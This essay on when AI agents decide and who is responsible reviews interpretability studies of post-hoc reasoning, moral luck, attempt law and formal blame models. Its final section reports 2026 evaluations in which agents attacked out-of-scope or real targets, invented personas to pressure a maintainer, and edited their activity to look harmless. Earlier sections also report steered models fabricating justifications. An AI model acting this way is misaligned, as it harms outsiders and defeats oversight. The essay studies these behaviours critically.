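An agent that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before a tool call may reach its decision through that reasoning, or it may decide first and then write reasoning that only justifies the decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined this in two models trained to reason in writing, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model had to decide whether to call a tool on two sets of requests.

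They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to predict this decision from the activations before the first token of reasoning. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case that ended in a tool call above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets. Its accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and rose back to almost 1 by the end.

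They then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool, using 100 requests for each condition. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model | Set of requests | Call changed to no call | No call changed to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

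The written reasoning often supported the altered decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it could not play music. After steering, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response. Two other language models classified Qwen3-4B's responses on When2Call. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering had induced a call, and classified 53 of these responses as inventing facts, values or user wishes to justify the call.

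Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so they may have altered its reasoning and final decision as well as any decision it had already made. This makes their result less clear evidence that the model decides before it reasons. Their probe's readings before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80 percent of cases, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern in five smaller models not specially trained to reason. On most yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible, a probe could predict the models' answers before they wrote their reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. On logical deduction, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most on this task, so they probably worked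 out some of those answers as they wrote.

They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, it changed at most 20 percent of the time. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer in more than half of the cases, even though those answers had been almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning began. The reasoning text can therefore change an answer that a model had already reached.

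Steering sometimes led these models to state true premises and then draw a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that something other than the written reasoning determines the answer. They acknowledge that the steering was still active when the model wrote the answer, so it may have affected the answer directly. Steering had little effect when they tried it on a model trained to reason.

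The difficulty of the task seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared a probe with another language model that read only the written reasoning and judged whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the answer long before it was apparent from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the model reading the text became more accurate together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones.

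Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 percent on the easier questions and 30 percent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions was therefore unnecessary. Passages in which a model backtracked or announced a sudden insight appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, which suggests that they accompanied real changes inside the model.

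*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that written reasoning can change a model's decision. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed a conversation and had to decide when to speak up. Without written reasoning, it spoke at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6 percent of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning, those rates were 23.2 percent and 57.9 percent. A probe could detect the decision only once the reasoning was under way. In a version that Mendi and Bent trained to answer directly, the decision was already detectable at the end of the prompt.

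If the disk agent gets a familiar request with an obvious answer, it may therefore be close to a decision before it writes anything. It is more likely to decide while writing if the right action depends on what is in the archive folder and which records the firm still needs.

### When a preference becomes a commitment

The action a model favors can change several times, so researchers need a rule for when it has committed to one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) proposes tracking which of a fixed set of answers the model would favor as it writes, and counting the model as committed once this preference stops changing. This definition does not depend on a probe, but a probe can then test whether the preference can be recovered from the model's activations.

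In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar definition to an agent that moves through a grid. The agent, based on gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they made it choose immediately between left, right, up and down, and recorded the probability of each.

The average probability of the model's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The favored move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the point at which the model announced a move in the text could be identified, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

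In all 1,276 decisions, the agent made the move that was favored at the last point checked. The sampler drew tokens at random throughout, but the final draw never went against a clear preference. Chance could still have affected the outcome earlier by changing the direction of the reasoning.

Okcu and colleagues then transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, and the model's choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the activations gave them much less control. This suggests that the written reasoning determines much of the choice in this agent, and that changing the text can change a preference that would otherwise have stayed stable. A model can also contain the information it needs for a good decision without using it. In three cases they describe, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

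*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* reports a different result for a model that has just proposed an answer and may still go back on it. Changing a hidden signal of confidence at the end of the proposal was a more reliable way to influence whether the model did so than changing how confident the text sounded. The 2026 experiments altered only the tone of the written reasoning, whereas Okcu and colleagues replaced its content, so both results could hold for the same model.

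A volitionist might identify the agent's choice with the moment its preference becomes stable, but Okcu and colleagues can find that moment only by looking back from the end of the reasoning. Nothing they measured distinguishes the last change of preference from the five or so before it, except that no further change followed. Even a preference that changed at random would have a last change. The rise in probability to 0.92 shows that this agent's preference doesn't merely change at random, but the rise is gradual, and Mele's momentary act of deciding would have to occur somewhere within it.

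The choice may be better located in the cycle in which the model writes the first token that commits it to a particular tool. Before this cycle, different reasoning could still have changed the call. Afterwards, the models that Wu and colleagues tested usually carried on with the tool they had named. But the model outputs a token in this cycle, so placing the choice here gives little support to the view that the choice is complete before any output.

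### Libet's clock

Experiments on human decisions raised similar questions long before language models existed. In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face. They then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity, the *readiness potential*, that began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it.

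Most philosophers and many neuroscientists now reject the radical reading, which holds that the brain had already decided 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of deciding, so conscious decisions do not cause what people do. Mele objected that the early activity might be an urge or a preparation to move, which the volunteers could still have resisted. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that random fluctuations in brain activity trigger a movement whenever they cross a threshold. Averaging many recordings backward from the movement would then produce a slow build-up, even though nobody had decided anything when it began. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues found the usual readiness potential when people chose arbitrarily between two charities, but not when their choice determined which charity would benefit.

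These objections also apply to language models. A probe that predicts a tool call may have detected a leaning that later reasoning could reverse, and measuring backward from the result can make a gradual process look like an early decision. Unlike Libet, researchers who study models can return a model to exactly the same state, change one thing and see whether the action changes, which nobody can do with a volunteer's brain.

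Libet relied on people's reports of when they felt the urge to move. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) argues that psychologists should also measure whether people feel that a decision is their own. Most experiments on the sense of agency ask whether people feel in control of a movement or of its effects, such as a tone that follows a key press. A common indirect measure is how much people underestimate the time between a voluntary action and its effect. This measure needs an action and an effect, so it cannot detect a person's sense of having decided to do nothing.

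Kong proposes to treat this experience as a separate level, "Decision-level Agency", which people can have without moving. One reason is that AI systems can now influence people while those people are still deciding. A woman who sends an email that her AI assistant suggested may have full control over the click and know exactly what it will do, yet feel that the decision was hardly hers. Some people with schizophrenia experience certain thoughts as someone else's, so a sense of authorship can fail without any movement.

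Kong also regards deciding as a mental action, but a feeling of authorship does not show that it is one. Galen Strawson could accept that people feel they author their decisions and still hold that most decisions are a kind of reflex. Asking the disk agent whether it felt that the deletion was its own decision would not help either, because it would compute its answer after reading the question, just as the model in the guessing game produced its secret number only when the user asked for it.

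## Whether responsibility follows the choice or the outcome

Suppose two firms run copies of the same disk agent, and each copy deletes an old folder without looking inside. One folder holds drafts that nobody misses, and the other holds the records for a filing due on Friday. The copies made the same choice on the same evidence and sent the same command, but only one did any harm. Whether software can sensibly be blamed is a separate question, and the puzzle is just as hard when the agents are people. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both cars' brakes fail, but only one car has a child in its path. Most people would blame the driver who kills the child far more, although neither driver controlled where the child was.

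Philosophers call this *moral luck*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), it occurs when people correctly judge someone morally for something that depended to a significant extent on factors she did not control. Moral luck conflicts with the *control principle*, which holds that we may judge people morally for something only to the extent that it depends on what they control. Under this principle, we should not judge one person more harshly than another if they differ only in things beyond their control, so the two drivers should get equal blame.

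People readily apply the principle in simple cases. If you learn that somebody pushed the woman who stepped on your toes, you stop blaming her. Immanuel Kant wrote that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel. Nagel (1979) remarks in *Moral Luck* that Kant would presumably also have said that a bad will is just as bad when its plans fail.

### Nagel's and Williams's cases

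Bernard Williams introduced the expression "moral luck" in 1976 and expected it to sound like a contradiction. Thomas Nagel replied that people constantly violate the control principle, which holds that we are responsible only for what we control. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list several of his examples. A drunk driver who swerves onto the sidewalk may or may not kill a pedestrian. A gunman may commit murder or only attempted murder. Someone who leaves a baby's bathwater running has done something terrible if the baby drowns, but has merely been careless if it does not.

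Williams's main example was a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams thought that the painter's success could justify his decision, although he cannot know when he leaves whether he will succeed. Williams also described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a bystander does not feel, and he may want to make amends to the family. People who deny moral luck can use this idea to say that the careless driver who kills a child should feel worse than the one who doesn't, and should do more to make amends, but is not more to blame.

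Nagel argued that we cannot avoid the problem by judging only what people intend, because intentions depend on luck too. He was answering Adam Smith's view that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention. A man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a harmless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. Nagel called this *circumstantial* luck, and distinguished it from the drivers' *resultant* luck, which concerns how things turn out. People also have luck in their characters and in the earlier causes of their choices. If we set aside everything that depends on luck, Nagel wrote, the area left for moral judgment seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

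### Blame for more things

Michael Zimmerman defends the control principle by distinguishing the *scope* of responsibility, which is what a person is responsible for, from its *degree*, which is how responsible she is. Only the driver who kills the child is responsible for a death, so luck affects the scope of the drivers' responsibility. But Zimmerman thinks they are responsible to the same degree. On this view, only one copy of the disk agent would be responsible for a missed deadline, but neither would be more at fault than the other.

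This preserves much of what people ordinarily say, since it matters to the child's parents which driver killed her. Zimmerman also applies it to circumstances, where it is harder to believe. George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason, but he is deaf and never heard the insult. Georg has done nothing and intended nothing, so there is nothing for him to be responsible for. Zimmerman still holds that Georg is as responsible as George, because he would have freely done the same if he had heard the insult.

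Critics doubt that someone can be responsible without being responsible for anything. They also doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would freely have done. Nathan Hanna imagines Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits needed to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated with the Nazis if she had lived under them, but Hanna finds it implausible that she is as culpable as someone who did. These objections count against extending the view to circumstances. They are weaker in the drivers' case, because both drivers actually neglected their brakes and we can blame them equally for that.

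David Enoch supports the same conclusion with the example of a basketball coach deciding which player should take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her decision by the probabilities she had, without waiting to see whether the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we have reason to care about moral judgments of this kind because they predict what people will do next better than one result does. An engineer deciding whether to keep the disk agent would agree, because a copy that deletes folders without looking inside is equally unreliable whether or not the first folder it deleted mattered.

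### The case for counting outcomes

Michael Moore points out that people feel guiltier about doing harm than about only risking it, and resent others more for doing it. He thinks the best explanation is that people who do harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks philosophers misunderstand the ordinary idea of control. A gunman who hits his victim did not control the wind, but nobody would normally say he lacked control over the shot. In Moore's view, luck should excuse people only when something freakish happens.

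The evidence about people's reactions supports Moore less than it seems to. When Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery asked participants to compare two people whose conduct differed only in its outcome, the participants tended to blame them equally. When each participant read about only one of the two, those who read about the more harmful outcome assigned more blame. But they also judged the person to be more negligent, and this accounted for nearly all of the difference in blame. They may have inferred the negligence from the harm. A manager who reads about the agent only after the firm has missed its deadline could easily make the same inference.

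Michael Otsuka's argument depends less on such reactions. He replaces the control principle with a weaker one, on which people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. A careful driver who hits a dog that runs into the road is therefore not to blame. A reckless driver could have avoided all blame by driving carefully. Otsuka thinks that because this driver knowingly took a risk, he can be more to blame if it turns out badly, much as a gambler has to accept his losses.

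Otsuka's argument seems the best case for counting outcomes, because it excuses the people whom the control principle most plausibly excuses. But a defender of Zimmerman can say that the reckless driver is responsible for a death, as the gambler is for a debt, without being more blameworthy. Otsuka needs to explain why the bad result should increase how much the driver is to blame, and not only what the driver is to blame for.

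Tiffany, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, sets out premises that could support blaming a gunman who kills more than an equally responsible one who tries and fails. The blame a person deserves depends both on how responsible she is and on how wrong her action was, so the two gunmen can deserve different amounts of blame if killing is a worse wrong than trying to kill. The argument depends on how we count and describe actions. On Davidson's view, both gunmen may have made the same finger movement, and the only difference is that we can describe one of these movements as a killing. Somebody who thinks that a movement cannot become more wrong once it is finished will not accept that killing is the worse wrong in the sense the argument requires.

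Robert Hartman argues that accepting circumstantial luck while rejecting resultant luck is inconsistent. He imagines three would-be murderers with the same plan. Sneezy sneezes before she can pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. If Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target because of a sneeze, then by analogy Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye because of a bird. Critics reply that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy. This seems right if Sneezy had decided to fire and only the sneeze stopped her, but the critics then have to explain why she differs from Jenny. A plausible explanation is that Sneezy had already made her choice, while Jenny never faced one.

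### Attempts in criminal law

Criminal courts do not punish people merely for deciding to commit a crime. According to *§ 27.02 General Principles*, part of a treatise on criminal law, a person commits an attempt only if she intends an offense and takes a step toward it that goes beyond preparation. The law requires this step partly because other people cannot easily know what she has decided, and partly because she can still change her mind.

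Lawyers have long disagreed about where preparation ends and an attempt begins. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Buying a kitchen knife would not normally do so, but waiting with it outside an enemy's house at night might. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, from the same treatise, explains that the test broadens liability for attempts. The test's premise is that someone who acts on such a purpose is dangerous enough for the state to intervene, even if she is not yet close to completing the crime.

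The test also covers attempts that could not have succeeded. Suppose a man shoots a pillow, believing it is his sleeping rival. Hawaii's statute, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt*, follows the Code in judging his conduct under the circumstances "as the person believes them to be", so he is guilty of an attempt. New Jersey's statute, as CounselStack prints it, would also make him guilty, because he fired with the purpose of causing a death without having to do anything more. For other attempts, it refers to the circumstances as "a reasonable person would believe them to be". Suppose a woman buys a phone that she wrongly believes is stolen. In Hawaii, she could be guilty of attempting to receive stolen goods, but in New Jersey she could have a defense if a reasonable person would not have believed the phone was stolen.

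These rules follow the choice once the person has begun to act on it, but sentences and damages often depend on the outcome. In the United States, courts generally punish murder more severely than attempted murder, and a careless driver usually owes damages only if someone gets hurt. H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter punishment for failing when he may be just as wicked and dangerous as one who succeeds. The Model Penal Code goes some way toward his view by setting the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes, at least for some offenses.

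A legislature could punish completed crimes more severely than attempts without believing in moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that legislators might do so to balance deterrence against privacy, among other reasons. The law is therefore weak evidence about how blameworthy people are, but it shows that a legal system can use the choice to decide guilt and the outcome to help decide the sentence.

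### Blame as a comparison of options

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses causal models to define three separate parts of moral responsibility: whether an action caused an outcome, how blameworthy the agent is for it, and whether the agent intended it.

Causation depends on what actually happened. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not thrown hers. The bottle would have broken either way, yet her throw caused it to break. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get this result by holding fixed that Billy did not throw. If Suzy had not thrown either, the bottle would not have broken. An action is an actual cause of an outcome only if both occurred.

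Blameworthiness depends on probabilities from before the agent acts. To find how blameworthy action *a* is for a bad outcome, we compare it with each alternative *a*′:

δ(*a*, *a*′) = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a*′))

This is how much more likely *a* makes the outcome. But people are less to blame for rejecting an alternative that would have cost them a great deal. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and nobody would blame him much for Tom's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the figure when the alternative has the higher cost, *c*:

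Blameworthiness relative to *a*′ = δ(*a*, *a*′) × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

*N* is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest degree for any alternative.

For example, the disk agent can delete the archive, compress the logs or ask for a larger disk. As before, a delete command destroys the archive with probability 0.9, and the other two options do not affect it. Suppose that deleting costs 0, compressing costs 2 in extra time, asking costs 6, and *N* is 10.

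| Alternative to deleting | Extra chance of losing the archive | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the logs | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 × 8/10 = 0.72 |
| Ask for a larger disk | 0.9 | 6 | 0.9 × 4/10 = 0.36 |

The agent's degree of blameworthiness for losing the archive is 0.72. Its degree of blameworthiness for missing the deadline depends on how likely it was that the archive held Friday's records. If the agent put that probability at 5 percent, and losing the records would mean missing the deadline, the degree is 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.036.

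We could instead use the probabilities the agent should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would do this for a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings and prescribed it sincerely believing it was safe. If the archive contained a file stating that the firm needed the records on Friday, and the agent could easily have read it, we could replace the 5 percent with nearly 100 percent, which would raise the figure for the deadline to almost 0.72. Hawaii and New Jersey law differ in a similar way about some attempts. The definition works with either set of probabilities, so people who disagree about what the agent should have known will still disagree about its blame.

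The degree of blameworthiness also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which gives some odd results. In a case adapted from Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, not knowing that Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he did not use the poison. If we assign probability 1 to Black's success, the poisoning did not make Smith's death more likely, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result. They compare it with a more realistic case, in which a man votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, and point out that nobody could be certain the army would succeed. The formula likewise gives the disk agent no blame for losing an archive that a nightly cleanup was certain to delete.

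It is hard to believe that Jones is free of blame, but the figure measures only his blame for Smith's death. In *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, Swenson applies Zimmerman's distinction to such cases and defends the view that luck affects the scope of responsibility but not its degree. One could then say that Jones is as responsible as any other poisoner, though not for a death he could not have prevented. Comparing his overall blame with another poisoner's would require a further definition, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not give.

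### Intention as the reason for a choice

People can be equally blameworthy for an outcome but have very different intentions. A man who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one may be fully blameworthy for that one death under the formula, though he acted to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that some people would prefer to say "responsible" here. Under their definition of intention, he differs from a murderer because he would still have diverted the trolley if doing so had made no difference to the death.

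*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether an agent intends an outcome. In its simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not bother with the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

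Two complications make the full definition longer. An agent may need several reasons to act, like Alice, who gives to charity only because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her taxes. An agent may also intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others. Let π be the agent's policy, and π̂ an alternative policy. *Y* is a set of variables, and *W* specifies the *settings*, or background circumstances, in which each of them matters. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in its actual setting if the outcome and setting belong to some *Y* and *W* that meet two conditions:

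- EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with the variables in *Y* fixed in the settings *W* at the values π would give them)
- The inequality fails if we remove anything from *Y* or *W*.

The second condition removes side effects. If signing up for the charity's newsletter wasn't part of Alice's reason for giving, we can drop it from *Y* without affecting the inequality.

Suppose that the disk agent assigns a utility of 10 to free space and −1 to sending a command, and that it knows about the permission rule. Deleting the archive then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and doing nothing has a utility of 0.

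| What we guarantee if the agent does nothing | Expected utility of doing nothing | Did the agent intend it by deleting? |
|---|---|---|
| Space becomes free whenever the rule would have allowed the deletion | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Yes |
| The archive disappears whenever the rule would have allowed the deletion | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Yes |
| The firm misses its deadline | 0 | No |

The agent intends the archive to disappear because that is how it frees the space. It does not intend the deadline to be missed, even if it is certain this will happen. Lawyers sometimes treat such near-certain side effects as *indirectly* intended. Ward and colleagues exclude them from their definition of intention, so under that definition a man who bombs a plane for the insurance does not intend the passengers' deaths. He would still be highly blameworthy for them.

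Intention in this sense depends on which variables the modeler chooses, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found with their own definition. If an engineer uses separate variables for the disappearance of the archive and the loss of Friday's records, the agent intends only the disappearance, but if she combines them, it intends both. She therefore needs a reason to separate them, such as evidence that the agent itself distinguishes an old folder from the records inside it.

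Ward and colleagues also changed Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intention, in which an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible among those it is trying to affect. They describe a program that recommends addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible outcome for the program, but the program can't influence it. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to watch only when he is asleep. Under the new one, it intentionally causes him to watch only in cases where its recommendation makes a difference.

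Ward and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own causal model, which represents how it believes the world works. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, but the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome there.
2. Fixing the outcome in that setting then changes nothing, because it would have occurred anyway.
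3. We could therefore remove the setting from *W* without affecting the inequality, which contradicts the second condition.
4. So the alternative must lead to a different outcome in that setting, which makes the agent's decision an actual cause.

The theorem concerns the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He has caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to run anyone over, because in his model the pedestrian was a stranger.

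The theorem also has an awkward consequence when the agent knows that something else might cause the same outcome. Suppose the disk agent thinks there is a small chance that tonight's cleanup will delete the archive anyway, and this turns out to be true. Deleting the archive now makes no difference to whether it is there tomorrow, so under the theorem the agent does not intentionally cause its absence in that case, even though it sent the command for that purpose. Both formal accounts compare an action with its alternatives, and both assign less responsibility to an agent whose harm would have occurred anyway.

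### Testing an agent's intentions

Nobody can read an agent's causal model and utilities directly from its program, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioral version of the definition. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was at least part of the agent's reason for choosing its original policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose the best policy whichever outcome is guaranteed, and abandons a policy only when another does strictly better in the original situation.

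They applied this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on these levels, it still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what the agent did, even though the designers had rewarded it for getting the coin. Other agents, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once they had the coin, so they did intend to get it. In ordinary levels, both kinds of agent run to the right and reach the coin, so an observer who looked only at the outcome could not tell them apart.

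Ward and colleagues present a few conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 as demonstrations, and these are their only tests on language models. In one, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioral definition, this change in advice is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

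In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When he asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if he mentioned a banana himself but continued if he mentioned an apple, so it had not intended to make him say "apple". When the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to make him say "monkey" and changed its approach once he had, so it had intended this intermediate step too.

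Ward and colleagues doubt the result of the last test. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English. It refused when the user added, naming the explosive, that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made avoiding harm more important to GPT-4 than being helpful. In either case, the addition did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

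This problem affects any test that guarantees an outcome by describing it in a prompt. A single changed reply is also weak evidence, since random sampling alone could have changed it. An engineer could test the disk agent better by actually freeing the space before making the request, running the agent many times, and comparing how often it sends the delete command with how often it does so when the space hasn't been freed. She could use a server that blocks every deletion, because the test depends on what the agent selects and not on what happens to the archive.

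### Choices that never took effect

Suppose the agent chooses to delete the archive, but the archive survives. In one run a permission rule blocks the command, in another the server is a dummy copy, and in a third the process crashes before the agent outputs any text. The table is based on the assumptions that deleting the archive would be a crime and that software could commit one.

| Run | Law of attempts | Blameworthiness for losing the real archive | Does the agent intentionally cause the deletion in its own model? |
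|---|---|---|---|
| A rule blocks the command | attempt | 0.72 | yes, unless its model includes the block |
| The server is a dummy | attempt | 0.72, if we use the beliefs of an agent that takes it for the real one | yes, if it takes the dummy for the real server |
| The process crashes | probably no attempt | 0.72 if the action is the selection, none if it is the command | yes, if the action is the selection and its model leaves out the crash |

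Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would give the blocked run the same figure as a run in which the archive disappears, because they use the probabilities from before the agent acted. The blocked run lacks only causation, since nothing can be an actual cause of a loss that did not occur. They do not say how to combine causation, blameworthiness and intention into one judgment. They cite experiments by Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an action is mainly by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the action caused when deciding on punishment. Zimmerman could agree with the equal figures. Otsuka could say that the agent in the blocked run deserves less blame because its risk turned out well.

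Ward and colleagues hold that intention depends on the agent's own model rather than on success. If the agent has never heard of the permission rule, the command deletes the archive in its model, so it intentionally causes the deletion there, like the man who believes he has shot his rival. If the agent knows about the rule, its model includes a setting in which the archive survives whatever the agent does, and it intentionally causes nothing in that setting. Yet it sent the command because of the settings in which the rule would allow it. For attempt law, it would make more sense to say that an agent intends an outcome if it would intentionally cause that outcome in at least one setting it considers possible.

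Whether the agent is blameworthy in the crashed run depends on where the modeler puts its action. If the action is the selection, the crash happened afterwards, like the block, and the agent is as blameworthy as before. Allowing for a 1 percent chance of a crash lowers the figure slightly in every run, from 0.72 to 0.99 × 0.72, or about 0.71. If the action is the command, the agent took no action that could be blameworthy. A criminal court would probably agree with this second view, because a decision alone is not a substantial step. The usual reasons for requiring such a step apply only partly to a language model, since an engineer may be able to read a selection from its activations. But that selection might not have lasted until the command, because a model's favored action can change several times as it reasons.

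## Who answers for what artificial agents choose and do

The dummy server, the blocked command and the completed deletion all had real counterparts in 2026. These occurred in cybersecurity tests, in which developers and outside evaluators gave an agent a hacking task to find out how capable it was. The testers switched off the filters that normally stop a model from carrying out attacks. In each case, an agent attacked something the testers had not meant it to attack.

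### An attack inside a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The runs were simulated, so no live system was at risk.

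AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking is better than not asking, but an agent that accepts such a reply still doesn't know whether it is allowed to proceed.

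The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. If it believed the targets were real, it resembles the man who shoots a pillow believing it is his rival, but if it knew they were simulated, it is more like an actor who stabs a colleague with a rubber knife. The 29.2 percent figure does not distinguish between these cases.

The figure also doesn't describe how Astra behaves in general. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports another simulation, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra did better than Sol in this simulation, although it did worse in the other test. An engineer who wants to know what Astra would do on her own server needs a test that resembles that server.

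### An attack that a person stopped

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes an earlier test in which agents had access to the open internet. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

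In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm but notes that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). These were not all independent choices, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

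A person who did the same would have gone well beyond preparation, so the law of attempts would apply if she had the necessary intent. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

AISI accepts part of the responsibility. It had deliberately allowed internet access, had no live monitoring designed for the test, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" without such restrictions.

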